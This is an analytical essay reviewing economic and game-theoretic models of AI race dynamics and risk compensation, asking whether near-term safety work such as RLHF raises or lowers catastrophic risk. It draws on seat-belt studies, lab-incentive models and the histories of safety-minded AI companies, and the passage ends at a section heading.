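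Gan measures both forces by asking how much safer another month of delay must make the industry before a lab will accept it. The unit is cumulative hazard, which adds up the danger of each month (a total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe). A common rule accepts another month if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025, which is simply the monthly cost of waiting for profits. A racing lab demands

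3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.0825

The first term is the downside of waiting, multiplied by three because the lab ignores two-thirds of the losses. The second term reflects the contest, where 0.075 measures how much a head start helps, 2 is the number of rivals, and 0.5 is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. For racing labs to accept a month of delay, it must therefore do 33 times as much good as a common rule would require.

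| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only: each lab counts all the harm from its own speed | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Shared hazard only: speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that delays takeoff by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

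Neither force alone produces the full race. Removing the contest before the other force closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the other force closes only 39%, so the contest's share averages about 65%.

The full common rule is so strict that labs would almost stop capability research. They would still finish takeoff, but only because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, and so grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months. The version with a 12-month limit is easier to imagine, but it still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

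Gan also calculated what would happen if every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75.0% to 53.6% if the labs were racing, but it would be 4.1% if they followed a common rule. Diminishing returns limit the improvement in the race, since five times the computing power makes safety knowledge grow only 1.6 times as fast. Racing labs also raise the share of computing power they put into capability research from 50% to 75%. Gan's other results imply that the risk would have fallen to about 46% if that share had stayed at 50%, so the labs' extra speed undoes roughly a quarter of the benefit. The rest of the gap between the race and the common rule is due to how fast the labs were already going. The common rule alone, without any extra safety research, lowers the risk to 5.8%.

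The model probably exaggerates how much the labs would speed up. Its labs use 25% of their computing power for safety and 75% for research, which leaves none for customers. A real company would take the lost revenue into account, but the labs in the model care only about what they will be worth after takeoff.

The inputs are assumptions about a scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research. Gan set the value of a head start so that labs in the model would choose to spend that much. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain a race of that speed, and what would follow, but not whether real labs race. If the risk at full speed were 25%, the common rule would reduce it to 3.8%, a gap of 21 percentage points compared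 with 69 in the main scenario.

Labs could also reach the slower pace if each published all its capability findings immediately, since none could then get ahead. But in practice labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals would also read what they publish. An agreement about safety audits alone, such as the White House accord of September 2026, would not reduce what each lab gains from speed.

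### When danger restrains rivals

In Gan's model, labs cannot change pace in response to one another, as real companies can. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety advances at a steady rate, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible whenever the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. The firms race if the danger is low, and hold back out of self-interest, without any government rule, if it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can sustain itself, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

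Near-term safety work could have two opposite effects in this model. If it makes safety advance faster, the firms can sustain restraint more easily because they don't have to wait as long for safety to catch up. If it makes AI less dangerous when capability is ahead of safety, it weakens the fear that held the firms back. Even when safety advances very fast, both firms could keep racing at some levels of danger.

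Company leaders have described the problem in similar terms. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange, then studies two firms that can each permanently stop racing. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and knows that the other is rational, both stop at or before a definite point. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster strikes can become self-sustaining, because a firm that stops cannot count on its rival to notice and stop too.

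This differs from the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that knowledge of rivals adds to the danger, because their teams learn how close the race is and then choose only once. They can use this knowledge only to judge when cutting corners would benefit them, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use what they see to reward restraint. But openness does not always help these firms, because at middling levels of trust, faster news can lead each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

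Firms may race to build AGI even when they would be better off if nobody built it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. With more firms, the industry puts more into speed, and beyond a critical number they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

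Their model complicates R3 in another way. In it, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of doom when there are few firms and raises it when there are many. Any extra money that developers earn from safer chatbots could therefore make them more careful if there are few of them and more reckless if there are many.

### A race between paid volunteers

Models assume that competitors calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technological race. Every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development,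 which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last.

| Choices in a round | You earn | Your rival earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 1 | 1 |
| You safe, rival unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| You unsafe, rival safe | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Both unsafe | 2 | 2 |

The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a winner who always played unsafe, and half that for one who played unsafe half the time.

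Players could gain by being slightly less safe than their rival. In a nine-round race in the 90% group, two players who always chose safe would each earn 59 units. If one of them switched to unsafe for a single round, that player would win the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback, for an expected 99 units. But if both always played unsafe, they would tie and could each expect about 7 units.

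After the first round, players chose unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in advance that players facing 90% would be more careful than players facing 60%, and that players' general taste for risk would affect their choices, but they found no evidence for either prediction. They then looked for other patterns and found that players who had fallen behind tended to choose unsafe more often than players who were ahead.

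This finding is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed analysis, it only just reaches statistical significance, and it applies to rounds that follow a safe choice by both players. After a player's own unsafe choice, the pattern disappears or reverses. The rival's last move was a better predictor. A player's odds of playing unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so, although this doesn't prove that one move caused the next.

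The experiment also leaves the central part of R3 untested. Every player had one rival and the same prize, so it can't show whether a larger prize makes people less careful. And a setback hurt only the winner, whereas the catastrophe in the models hurts everyone. The experiment does suggest that people in a race match each other's carelessness, and that raising the personal risk from 60% to 90% may do little to stop them.

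### When the rivals are states

Companies race for profit, but states also race for power over one another. In a simple model, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Under this definition, a state that pauses for safety while its rival continues becomes less secure, so both cut safety to the minimum. The formula almost guarantees this conclusion because it has no term for a disaster that would strike both states.

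Other models include that disaster, and their outcomes depend on how bad losing would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) lets the size of the winner's advantage vary, and argues that self-interest could lead two countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states choosing between deploying a risky technology now and waiting until they understand it better. In their model, greater enmity between the states either raises the risk or has no effect. They suggest that if the United States were developing a new weapon, Britain would probably not sacrifice safety to catch up, but Russia might.

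A close race can be safer or more dangerous than an uneven one, depending on how hostile the rivals are and how far behind the weaker one is. The most dangerous rival is a bitter enemy far enough behind that it can win only by cutting corners on safety. A state with no chance of winning gives up, and one that has caught up can win without cutting corners. Staying slightly ahead of a hostile power could therefore be riskier than having a large lead or being tied.

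In American debates the rival is usually China, and the argument is that if the United States doesn't build superintelligence, China will. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, dismissed hopes for an international safety treaty as "fanciful" in 2024. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes him and argues that the race has a different structure. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. But if a race is likely enough to kill everyone, a country that expects its rival to stop does better by stopping too, so each side needs assurance that the other will stop. Whether leaders see the race this way depends largely on how dangerous they think superintelligence is, and American and Chinese leaders may not agree about that.

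*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials in a race between countries might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse. It adds that racing would encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

Talk of a race can have some of these effects before any race exists. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated such talk as a separate risk from a race itself, and warned that either could encourage developers to neglect safety and governance or make conflict more likely. They saw some truth in the talk, since companies were already competing for scarce researchers and China had announced ambitious goals, but they wanted researchers to look for ways of describing AI progress that would encourage cooperation. An anthology published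 by Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) similarly argues that calling AI geopolitics a race hides the political and economic forces that shape the technology.

The model in *Racing to Ruin* shows how such talk could be self-fulfilling. Fudenberg and Koh find that if each side thinks the other is too likely never to stop, every possible outcome is a race to disaster, even if both would in fact have stopped. With enough trust, two rational rivals almost always stop. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their model may apply to the United States and China as well as to companies. If so, a speech that persuades each government that the other is racing could do more harm than a modest rise in the value of AI.

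### How much the safety work adds

The obvious objection to the claim that near-term safety work speeds up the race is that developers and governments would be racing anyway. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, both limited only by financial and physical constraints. If they would be racing anyway, near-term safety work is to blame only for the speed it adds.

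Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much that might be. In the model, each lab has a business worth a third as much as the prize, which it keeps if it loses the contest. Gan's equations imply that if the prize were 20% larger and those businesses were unchanged, the 18-month takeoff would be about two months shorter and the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75% to 79%. A prize 5% larger would shorten the takeoff by about two weeks. If the businesses grew in proportion to the prize, the labs would not go any faster.

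RLHF seems to have produced at least some of this shared kind of value, since every major developer now uses it and even trailing companies have better products to sell. R3 is therefore weaker for techniques like this than it first appears. A method that one company kept to itself and used to win customers from the others would fit the premise better.

Safety work could also speed up a race by attracting new competitors. Habryka feared that ChatGPT, and the money it drew in, had done this. Gan puts the risk at 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four, so a fourth lab would raise the risk more than a 20% larger prize would. But a company that joined because AI had become profitable might have joined a little later anyway.

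Ferguson's point about constraints partly supports the race chain. If money is one of the few things that limit AI companies, then work that makes their products easier to sell loosens that limit. The effect should be largest when a company is short of money and smallest when investors are already offering it more than it can spend on chips.

The objection is more persuasive when applied to states. Stafford and colleagues recall that in 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations were flawed, but some worry remained until the first test in 1945. The United States went ahead anyway, partly because it had feared that Nazi Germany was building a bomb of its own. Governments wanted the bomb even though it was not safe or pleasant to use. A government might still want an AI system more if the system could be relied on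 to follow orders, so alignment could also add to strategic value, but none of these models estimates by how much.

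## When safer methods lead developers to take more risk

The last premise of the race chain, R4, is that near-term safety work adds more risk than it removes. A faster race between rivals is one way this could happen. Risk compensation is another, and it needs no rival, because a developer with a safer method can use it to build or release something more dangerous. Partial compensation for the same danger would not make R4 true. If a method halves a danger and the developer offsets a third of that reduction by taking more risk, everyone is still safer than before. For compensation to make R4 true, the added risk has to exceed the reduction, so the size of the effect matters, and most of the evidence on that comes from cars.

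### Seat belts, helmets and masks

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government made several car safety features mandatory, including seat belts for all occupants, steering columns that absorb energy in a crash, dual brakes and padded instrument panels (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman found evidence broadly consistent with drivers taking more risks after the rules came in. His 1975 journal article concluded more bluntly that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). According to Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*, he saw some evidence that fewer drivers were dying, but more pedestrians and cyclists were, and total deaths stayed the same.

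Several later economists found a smaller effect. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensating behaviour but thought the engineering benefits far outweighed it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or none. Peltzman accepted some criticisms of how he had used his data, and Chicago Booth concludes that seat belts save lives, though more reckless driving cancels part of the benefit.

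Seat-belt laws offer a cleaner test, because American states adopted them at different times. Belts don't protect pedestrians, so if they make drivers reckless, deaths outside the car should rise. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that belt use reduced deaths, though by much less than the federal road-safety agency assumed, and found no significant evidence that drivers compensated by driving less carefully. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver merely for not wearing a belt cut deaths inside cars by 5% to 9%, and in most versions of the analysis deaths outside cars did not change. The exceptions appeared when the analysis gave populous states more weight, and mainly concerned states that had tightened an existing law.

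Other economists think compensation is larger than this. Mannering, Maheshri and Winston (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, even though safety-conscious drivers were the most likely to have them. They inferred that drivers were trading the extra safety for faster trips. Maheshri and Winston (2026) have since argued, in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, that most road-safety research could not measure compensation. Crash tests suggest that a belt cuts the risk of death by 45%, but they point out that these tests leave out drivers' decisions, and that police reports leave out trips that ended without a crash. They make a partial exception for research that compares whole states, which can give credible answers about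 certain policies. The studies of belt laws make this kind of comparison.

Research on other protective equipment is just as mixed. Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021), in *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that Americans under mask orders spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home on average and went to restaurants more, but could not tell whether this raised or lowered transmission overall. In *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, researchers concluded that risk compensation was "at best partial". Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, had people wear an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those in helmets took more risks in laboratory tasks where a helmet could not protect them. Yet *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*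 cites a meta-analysis in which helmets reduced cyclists' injuries, with limited evidence of any harm.

Risk compensation cannot be zero everywhere. In *Notes on risk compensation*, Phil Trammell (2024) repeats a famous thought experiment about a car with no seat belts and a metal spike on the steering wheel, pointed at the driver's chest. Anyone would drive that car carefully. Trammell also suspects that studies miss some compensation because drivers take years to notice that their cars have become safer. Data on seat belt laws don't show this delayed effect, at least over the first few years. Anderson and colleagues estimated that deaths inside cars fell by about 5% in the year a law took effect and by more than 8% four or more years later.

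Compensation on the road therefore looks partial, and possibly small. But Trammell notes that the evidence for it is especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock-car series. His explanation, which matters for AI, is that going slightly faster can win a race but saves a commuter only a few minutes, so the racing driver has much more to gain from each bit of extra safety.

### When extra safety lowers the chance of survival

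Trammell makes the point with a model of a single AI lab. C is the capability of the AI that the lab releases, and S is the amount of safety work that other people have already done. The probability that everyone survives is

P = e^(−C/S)

C = 0 represents the most capable AI that poses no threat of catastrophe, so survival is certain at that level. Above it, more capability lowers the chance of survival, and more safety work makes that drop smaller.

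If there is a catastrophe, the lab gets 0. If there isn't, it gets C + k, where k is how much better the lab considers life without the risky AI than a catastrophe. The lab therefore chooses C to maximise

e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

As C increases, the lab's payoff rises at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and the chance of survival falls at a proportional rate of 1/S. The lab does best where these rates are equal, at C = S − k. If S is less than k, C stays at 0.

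In the table, k is 1. The last two columns add a ceiling on capability, which could come from cost, the state of the technology or a law.

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen, no ceiling | Chance of survival | Capability chosen, ceiling of 3 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

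When S rises from 2 to 4, the chance of survival would rise from 61% to 78% if the lab kept its capability at 1. Instead, the lab triples its capability, and the chance falls to 47%. The lab knows the odds exactly and is not making a mistake, because its expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89.

Trammell compares safety work to a better way of growing carrots. Carrots become cheaper, and a shopper who thinks carrots and potatoes are much the same buys more carrots and fewer potatoes. In the model, carrots stand for capability and potatoes for survival. Doubling S lets the lab have twice the capability at any given level of risk, just as the better growing method lets the shopper buy more carrots for the same money.

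In the model, safety work can lower the chance of survival only if k is positive, meaning that the lab considers life without the risky AI better than a catastrophe. Such a lab is cautious to begin with, so it has room to take more risk as methods get safer. If k = 0, the lab considers life without the AI as bad as a catastrophe, and the chance of survival is 37% however much safety work anyone does. If k is negative, the lab considers life without the AI even worse than a catastrophe, and safety work raises the chance of survival.

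If there is a ceiling, more safety work raises the chance of survival once the lab reaches it, because the lab can no longer respond by going further. But the chance starts from a low point, and S has to reach 6 before it is back at 61%, where it was when S was 2. Trammell thinks aviation followed a similar path. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once flying was common, better safety made each flight much less likely to crash, since passengers would gain little from a pilot who used the extra margin to fly recklessly.

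In this model, safety work can hurt when fear is holding a developer back, but it helps once the developer is already going as fast as it can. The seat-belt studies therefore cannot settle the question for AI, because most drivers are close to their maximum speed, while a developer with a very powerful system in its laboratory may be far below its own.

The result depends heavily on the formula's assumption that safety work helps at every level of capability. Suppose instead that S is 2 and someone invents a method that works as well as doubling S, but only for systems with a capability of 1 or less. The lab then stays at 1, because anything more capable is as dangerous as before, and the chance of survival rises from 61% to 78%. Trammell recommends looking for work like this, which improves the safety of systems that developers were going to release anyway, but not of those they were afraid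 to release.

Much near-term safety work may fit that description. A filter tuned to this year's chatbot might do little for a much stronger successor. This reduces the risk compensation problem if the developer knows about it, though critics usually count it as a weakness. A developer who doesn't know may become complacent instead. Trammell doubts that the problem goes away entirely. Survival is certain at C = 0 even without safety work, so safety work can only help at higher levels of capability, and over some range it must help more as capability rises.

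The model also leaves out two opposing effects. A lab might respond to outside safety work by doing less of its own, which would increase the risk. But a lab needs time to build something more capable, and until it does, the new method makes everyone safer.

### Adding competitors

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe studied the same problem for the case of several developers in a 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with Trager to turn their model into a web app, introduces it by asking readers to suppose that researchers discover how to align many AI systems with little loss of performance, and that every company and government learns how to do it. The puzzle is why the systems that companies release several years later are just as risky as they were before the discovery.

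The model starts from a curve that gives the best performance a company can achieve at each level of safety. The discovery raises the curve, so a company that kept its performance the same would have a safer system. But a company can outperform its rivals by giving up a little of the new safety, and if its rivals respond in the same way, the competition can eliminate the entire safety improvement.

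Companies cannot keep turning safety gains into performance forever, because performance has a practical limit, which Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, beyond which further gains are prohibitively expensive. Companies at the boundary cannot turn safety into performance, so anything that makes their systems safer reduces the risk. Companies below it may turn all of a small safety gain into performance. In one of the group's examples, total safety does not rise until alignment becomes cheap enough for the companies to reach the boundary. A small advance can therefore leave the risk unchanged where a large one would reduce it, and safety research may be most useful when companies care least about safety.

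Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, found a similar dip and recovery in a model where developers divide computing power between safety and performance. Making computing power cheaper for just one of two developers at first made disaster more likely, unless safety was easy to maintain at high performance. When it became so cheap that the other developer could hardly compete, the favoured developer could both win and be careful, and the chance of disaster fell towards zero.

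R4 requires safety work to raise the overall risk, not just fail to lower it. Modeling Cooperation says this can happen in the model, but only if the improvement works at all levels of performance and a particular formula decides who wins the competition. The group calls both assumptions "quite restrictive" and considers the outcome highly unlikely in practice. The first is close to the assumption that drives Trammell's result. R4 is therefore weakly supported if it rests on this kind of risk compensation alone, while the milder claim that some safety work achieves less than expected is much better supported.

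One of the model's assumptions, that safety work does not move the boundary, favours that work. RLHF probably did move it by making language models more useful. The group expects some compensation in such cases, but less than when companies are far below the boundary.

Two results described earlier suggest how much of a safety gain competitors might cancel by taking more risk. When Gan made racing labs spend five times as much of their computing power on safety, their extra speed undid roughly a quarter of the benefit. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players facing a maximum risk of 10% chose unsafe development 64% of the time, against 56% for players facing 60%. If a player's chance of a setback is the maximum risk times the share of unsafe choices, that chance was about 6% in the first group and 34% in the second. The additional unsafe choices cancelled only about 3% of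 the reduction in risk that the lower maximum would otherwise have brought. A game with such small stakes is a poor guide to AI companies, but in neither result did the extra risk-taking come close to cancelling the whole benefit.

### Are developers holding back?

The main objection to applying risk compensation to AI is that developers show little restraint, so safety work has little to undo. A commenter on Trammell's essay argued that risk compensation requires "meaningful restraint", meaning that safety worries hold people back a lot, and saw no sign of it. If developers move as fast as they can until they either succeed or destroy everything, safety work doesn't lead them to take more risk and is simply good. Trammell mostly agreed about the situation in 2024, but he expected developers to hold back more once they could build systems that promised enormous benefits and also posed large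 risks, because fear would then keep them much further below what they could do.

The objection is strong against the claim that safety work makes developers less afraid of catastrophe. It is weaker when applied to the other reasons developers hold back. A company might keep a chatbot off the market because it insults people, for example, and RLHF removed much of that restraint. Trammell himself suggests that RLHF may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have.

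This case is also worse for safety work than the models imply. In the models, safety work reduces the same danger that the developer then increases, so the two effects can cancel. But a technique that stops insults may do nothing to prevent catastrophe. If it leads a company to release a more capable system sooner, nothing offsets whatever risk of catastrophe that release adds. R4 could then be true even if compensation were slight. How often this happens depends on how much techniques that fix embarrassing behaviour also help with dangerous behaviour.

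Whether safety work could undo the restraint behind the pauses and delays of 2026 depends on why companies held back. A company waiting for a safeguard will move sooner if someone supplies one, but a company that is short of chips or whose product isn't ready will not. A short delay followed by full-speed development also leaves much less to undo than a lasting decision to stay below a certain level of capability.

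The industry's formal commitments do not suggest lasting restraint. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, but Gan notes that it has no penalties and lets them develop AI as fast as they like. Companies may be holding back particular systems without having agreed to hold back their research. Safety work could then lead to some earlier releases but have little effect on the overall pace of development.

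A limit on capability would remove much of the worry. In Trammell's example, if a law kept the lab's capability at 1, raising S from 2 to 4 would increase the chance of survival from 61% to 78%, because the lab could not respond to the extra safety by increasing capability. Trammell suggests policies that combine more safety work with such a limit.

### The dangerous valley

The lab in Trammell's model accepts a lower chance of survival because it expects to gain more than it loses. Nobody would have grounds to object if everyone else stood to gain and lose the same as the lab, but they do when other people bear most of the loss.

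Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) call this the "dangerous valley" problem in *Safeguarding the safeguards*. Even a selfish developer withholds a very badly aligned system, because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too and the system might not be much use. If a system is very well aligned, the developer releases it and society is mostly safe. The valley is the range between these extremes, where a system is safe enough for the developer to want to release it but too dangerous for society to want it released.

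Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release would be worth 10 to the developer and 30 to society as a whole, and that in a catastrophe the developer would lose 50 and society 1,000. The developer gains from a release when the chance of catastrophe is below 10/50, or 20%. Society gains only when it is below 30/1,000, or 3%. The valley is the range from 3% to 20%, where a release benefits the developer but harms society.

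| Chance of catastrophe if released | Does the developer release it? | Expected result for society |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | No | 0 |
| 18% | Yes | −150 |
| 10% | Yes | −70 |
| 2% | Yes | +10 |

Safety work that cuts a system's risk from 30% to 10% makes society worse off, because the developer releases a system it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory. Cutting the risk from 18% to 10% makes society better off, because the developer would have released the system anyway. To judge safety work, one therefore has to know what the developer would have done without it. Developers who show little restraint are already releasing dangerous systems, so any further improvement in safety reduces the risk to society.

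The valley can affect anyone who has a say over a release, including regulators and members of the public who put pressure on a company. It can also appear before a release. If a system might be dangerous during training, a safer training method could lead a developer to start a training run it would otherwise have avoided.

Guest and colleagues propose to narrow the valley by bringing the developer's decision closer to society's interests. A regulator that licensed releases could refuse any system with a risk above 3%. Cutting the risk from 30% to 10% would then do no harm, because the system still couldn't be released. A pledge to give away very large profits would also help. If it halved the developer's gain in the example, the developer would release a system only if the risk were below 10%, instead of 20%. They also want fewer organisations to be able to release dangerous systems. Governments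 could restrict access to very large computing clusters, and companies could protect their models from theft.

They do not think the valley is a reason to stop alignment work. They list four ways such work could backfire, roughly in order of expected harm, and the valley comes third, below work that advances capabilities more than safeguards and work that creates a false sense of security. They are confident that governments and foundations can reduce all four problems enough to make supporting alignment work highly beneficial. That confidence depends on measures such as licensing, so a funder who expects no licensing has less reason to share it.

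### Finding a danger and reducing it

Another commenter on Trammell's essay doubted that AI developers and people who work on AI safety want very different things. On this view, they mainly disagree about how large the risk is. If so, evidence about the risk could do more good than a safer method.

Trammell's model can show the difference between testing safety and improving it. Suppose S is really 2, but the lab believes it is 4. The lab chooses a capability of 3, and the chance of survival is 22%. If a test then reveals the true value, the lab cuts its capability to 1, and the chance of survival rises to 61%, although S is still 2. If the lab instead knows S from the start, raising it from 2 to 4 lowers the chance of survival from 61% to 47%.

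Tests can also lead a developer to take more risk. If the lab had thought S was 1, it would have released nothing risky, but learning that S was 2 would have led it to accept a 39% chance of catastrophe. Trammell recommends tests for cases where decision-makers underestimate the danger, but acknowledges that even these could backfire to some extent.

Shared evidence also helps when there are several developers, because the one that sees the least danger is the most likely to press ahead, even if all the others are cautious. The commenter who raised the objection about restraint argued that safety research gives developers a more similar picture of the risk, and that much technical work besides testing does this too. For example, developers who try to train a fault out of a model also learn how hard the fault is to remove.

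But a test can only restrain a developer that is willing to respond to it. If S is 8 but the lab with a ceiling of 3 believes it is 16, the lab chooses 3, and it still chooses 3 after a test corrects the mistake. Only a safer method would raise the chance of survival in that case. Someone who thinks developers will press ahead whatever they learn therefore has good reason to work on safer methods, while someone who thinks fear is holding them back has more reason to work on tests, or on rules that would keep developers from taking more risk as methods get safer.

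## Whether safety-minded companies slow the race or speed it up

People who feared what advanced AI might do helped found Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the three developers that now build the strongest public models. They usually defend this by arguing that it is better for careful developers to build a dangerous technology than careless ones. If so, a safety-minded company can lower the overall risk even while competing as hard as anyone. Otherwise, worry about AI has backfired by adding competitors to the race, which is more serious than any harm a chatbot filter could cause.

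### Companies founded in fear of AI

Shane Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and a year later he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". Google bought the company in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it seemed good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman, Musk and several others founded OpenAI that December.

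Anthropic grew out of a disagreement inside OpenAI. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was already debating the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, when he had no job in technology. By 2017 he was working on safety at OpenAI, and he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety and hoped they would cooperate instead. He hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that AI labs might form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Amodei and a group of colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021.

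Alexander tells this story to refute the theory that AI companies invented the danger to promote their products or get their competitors banned. It does so, at least for Amodei, who held these views long before he had a company to promote. The story is much weaker evidence on whether founding Anthropic helped. In 2017 Amodei's remedy for an arms race was cooperation between the existing labs, and four years later he started another lab. Distrust of an earlier company played a part in founding both OpenAI and Anthropic.

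### The argument for keeping up

The case for careful developers at the front has four premises:

- F1. Someone will build very powerful AI whether or not careful people take part.
- F2. Careful developers will build it more safely than others would.
- F3. Only a company near the front can study the strongest models and influence how the rest of the industry behaves.
- F4. Keeping up adds less danger than the extra care and influence remove.

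If all four are true, careful people should build AI and keep pace with the leaders. F4 often goes unstated, but the argument fails without it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains Anthropic's position that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He says Anthropic has tried to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that others have to compete on safety too. He calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the odds of disaster depend on how developers train their models, what safeguards they add, how well they can see what a model is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison of AI to a dice roll with fixed odds.

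### Would someone else build it anyway?

The claim that someone will build very powerful AI anyway is ambiguous. Few people doubt that someone would build it eventually, but a company that wants to justify hurrying needs the stronger claim that someone else would build it nearly as soon as the company would. Whether that is true depends partly on how many companies believe it, since each company that expects its rivals to press on has a reason to do the same.

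Jacob Coxon thinks this belief has trapped Anthropic's staff. He trained models at OpenAI, then spent four months at Anthropic before resigning on 8 September 2026. In the thread announcing his departure, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly", and so they felt they had to build superintelligence themselves. He described an atmosphere of "almost resignation" to Time magazine (quoted in *Bengio*, 2026). His colleagues, he said, had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was keep their heads down and make their own work as safe as possible.

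Coxon is hopeful about agreements between American companies, and recent statements by their leaders give him some support. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's call for a slower pace. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told Fortune (2026) that he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for all AI companies. Such statements are easy to make, and Karpf points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he made his proposal. A leader may lose less than its rivals from a rule that slows everyone. Even so, the statements make it harder to argue that a careful company has to hurry because its American rivals would never agree to slow down.

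China is a stronger reason to accept F1, because an agreement between American companies would not bind Chinese ones. Coxon doubts that the world is on course to prevent a global race, and thinks that preventing one might take something as drastic as a temporary ban on making models more capable. Bengio rejects the arguments that the United States must get there before China and that one American company must get there before another. He thinks that neither country and none of the companies is ready to build such AI safely. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks winning would make the United States safe, but it doesn't remove the worry that somebody unready will build it first.

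### How much safer are the careful companies?

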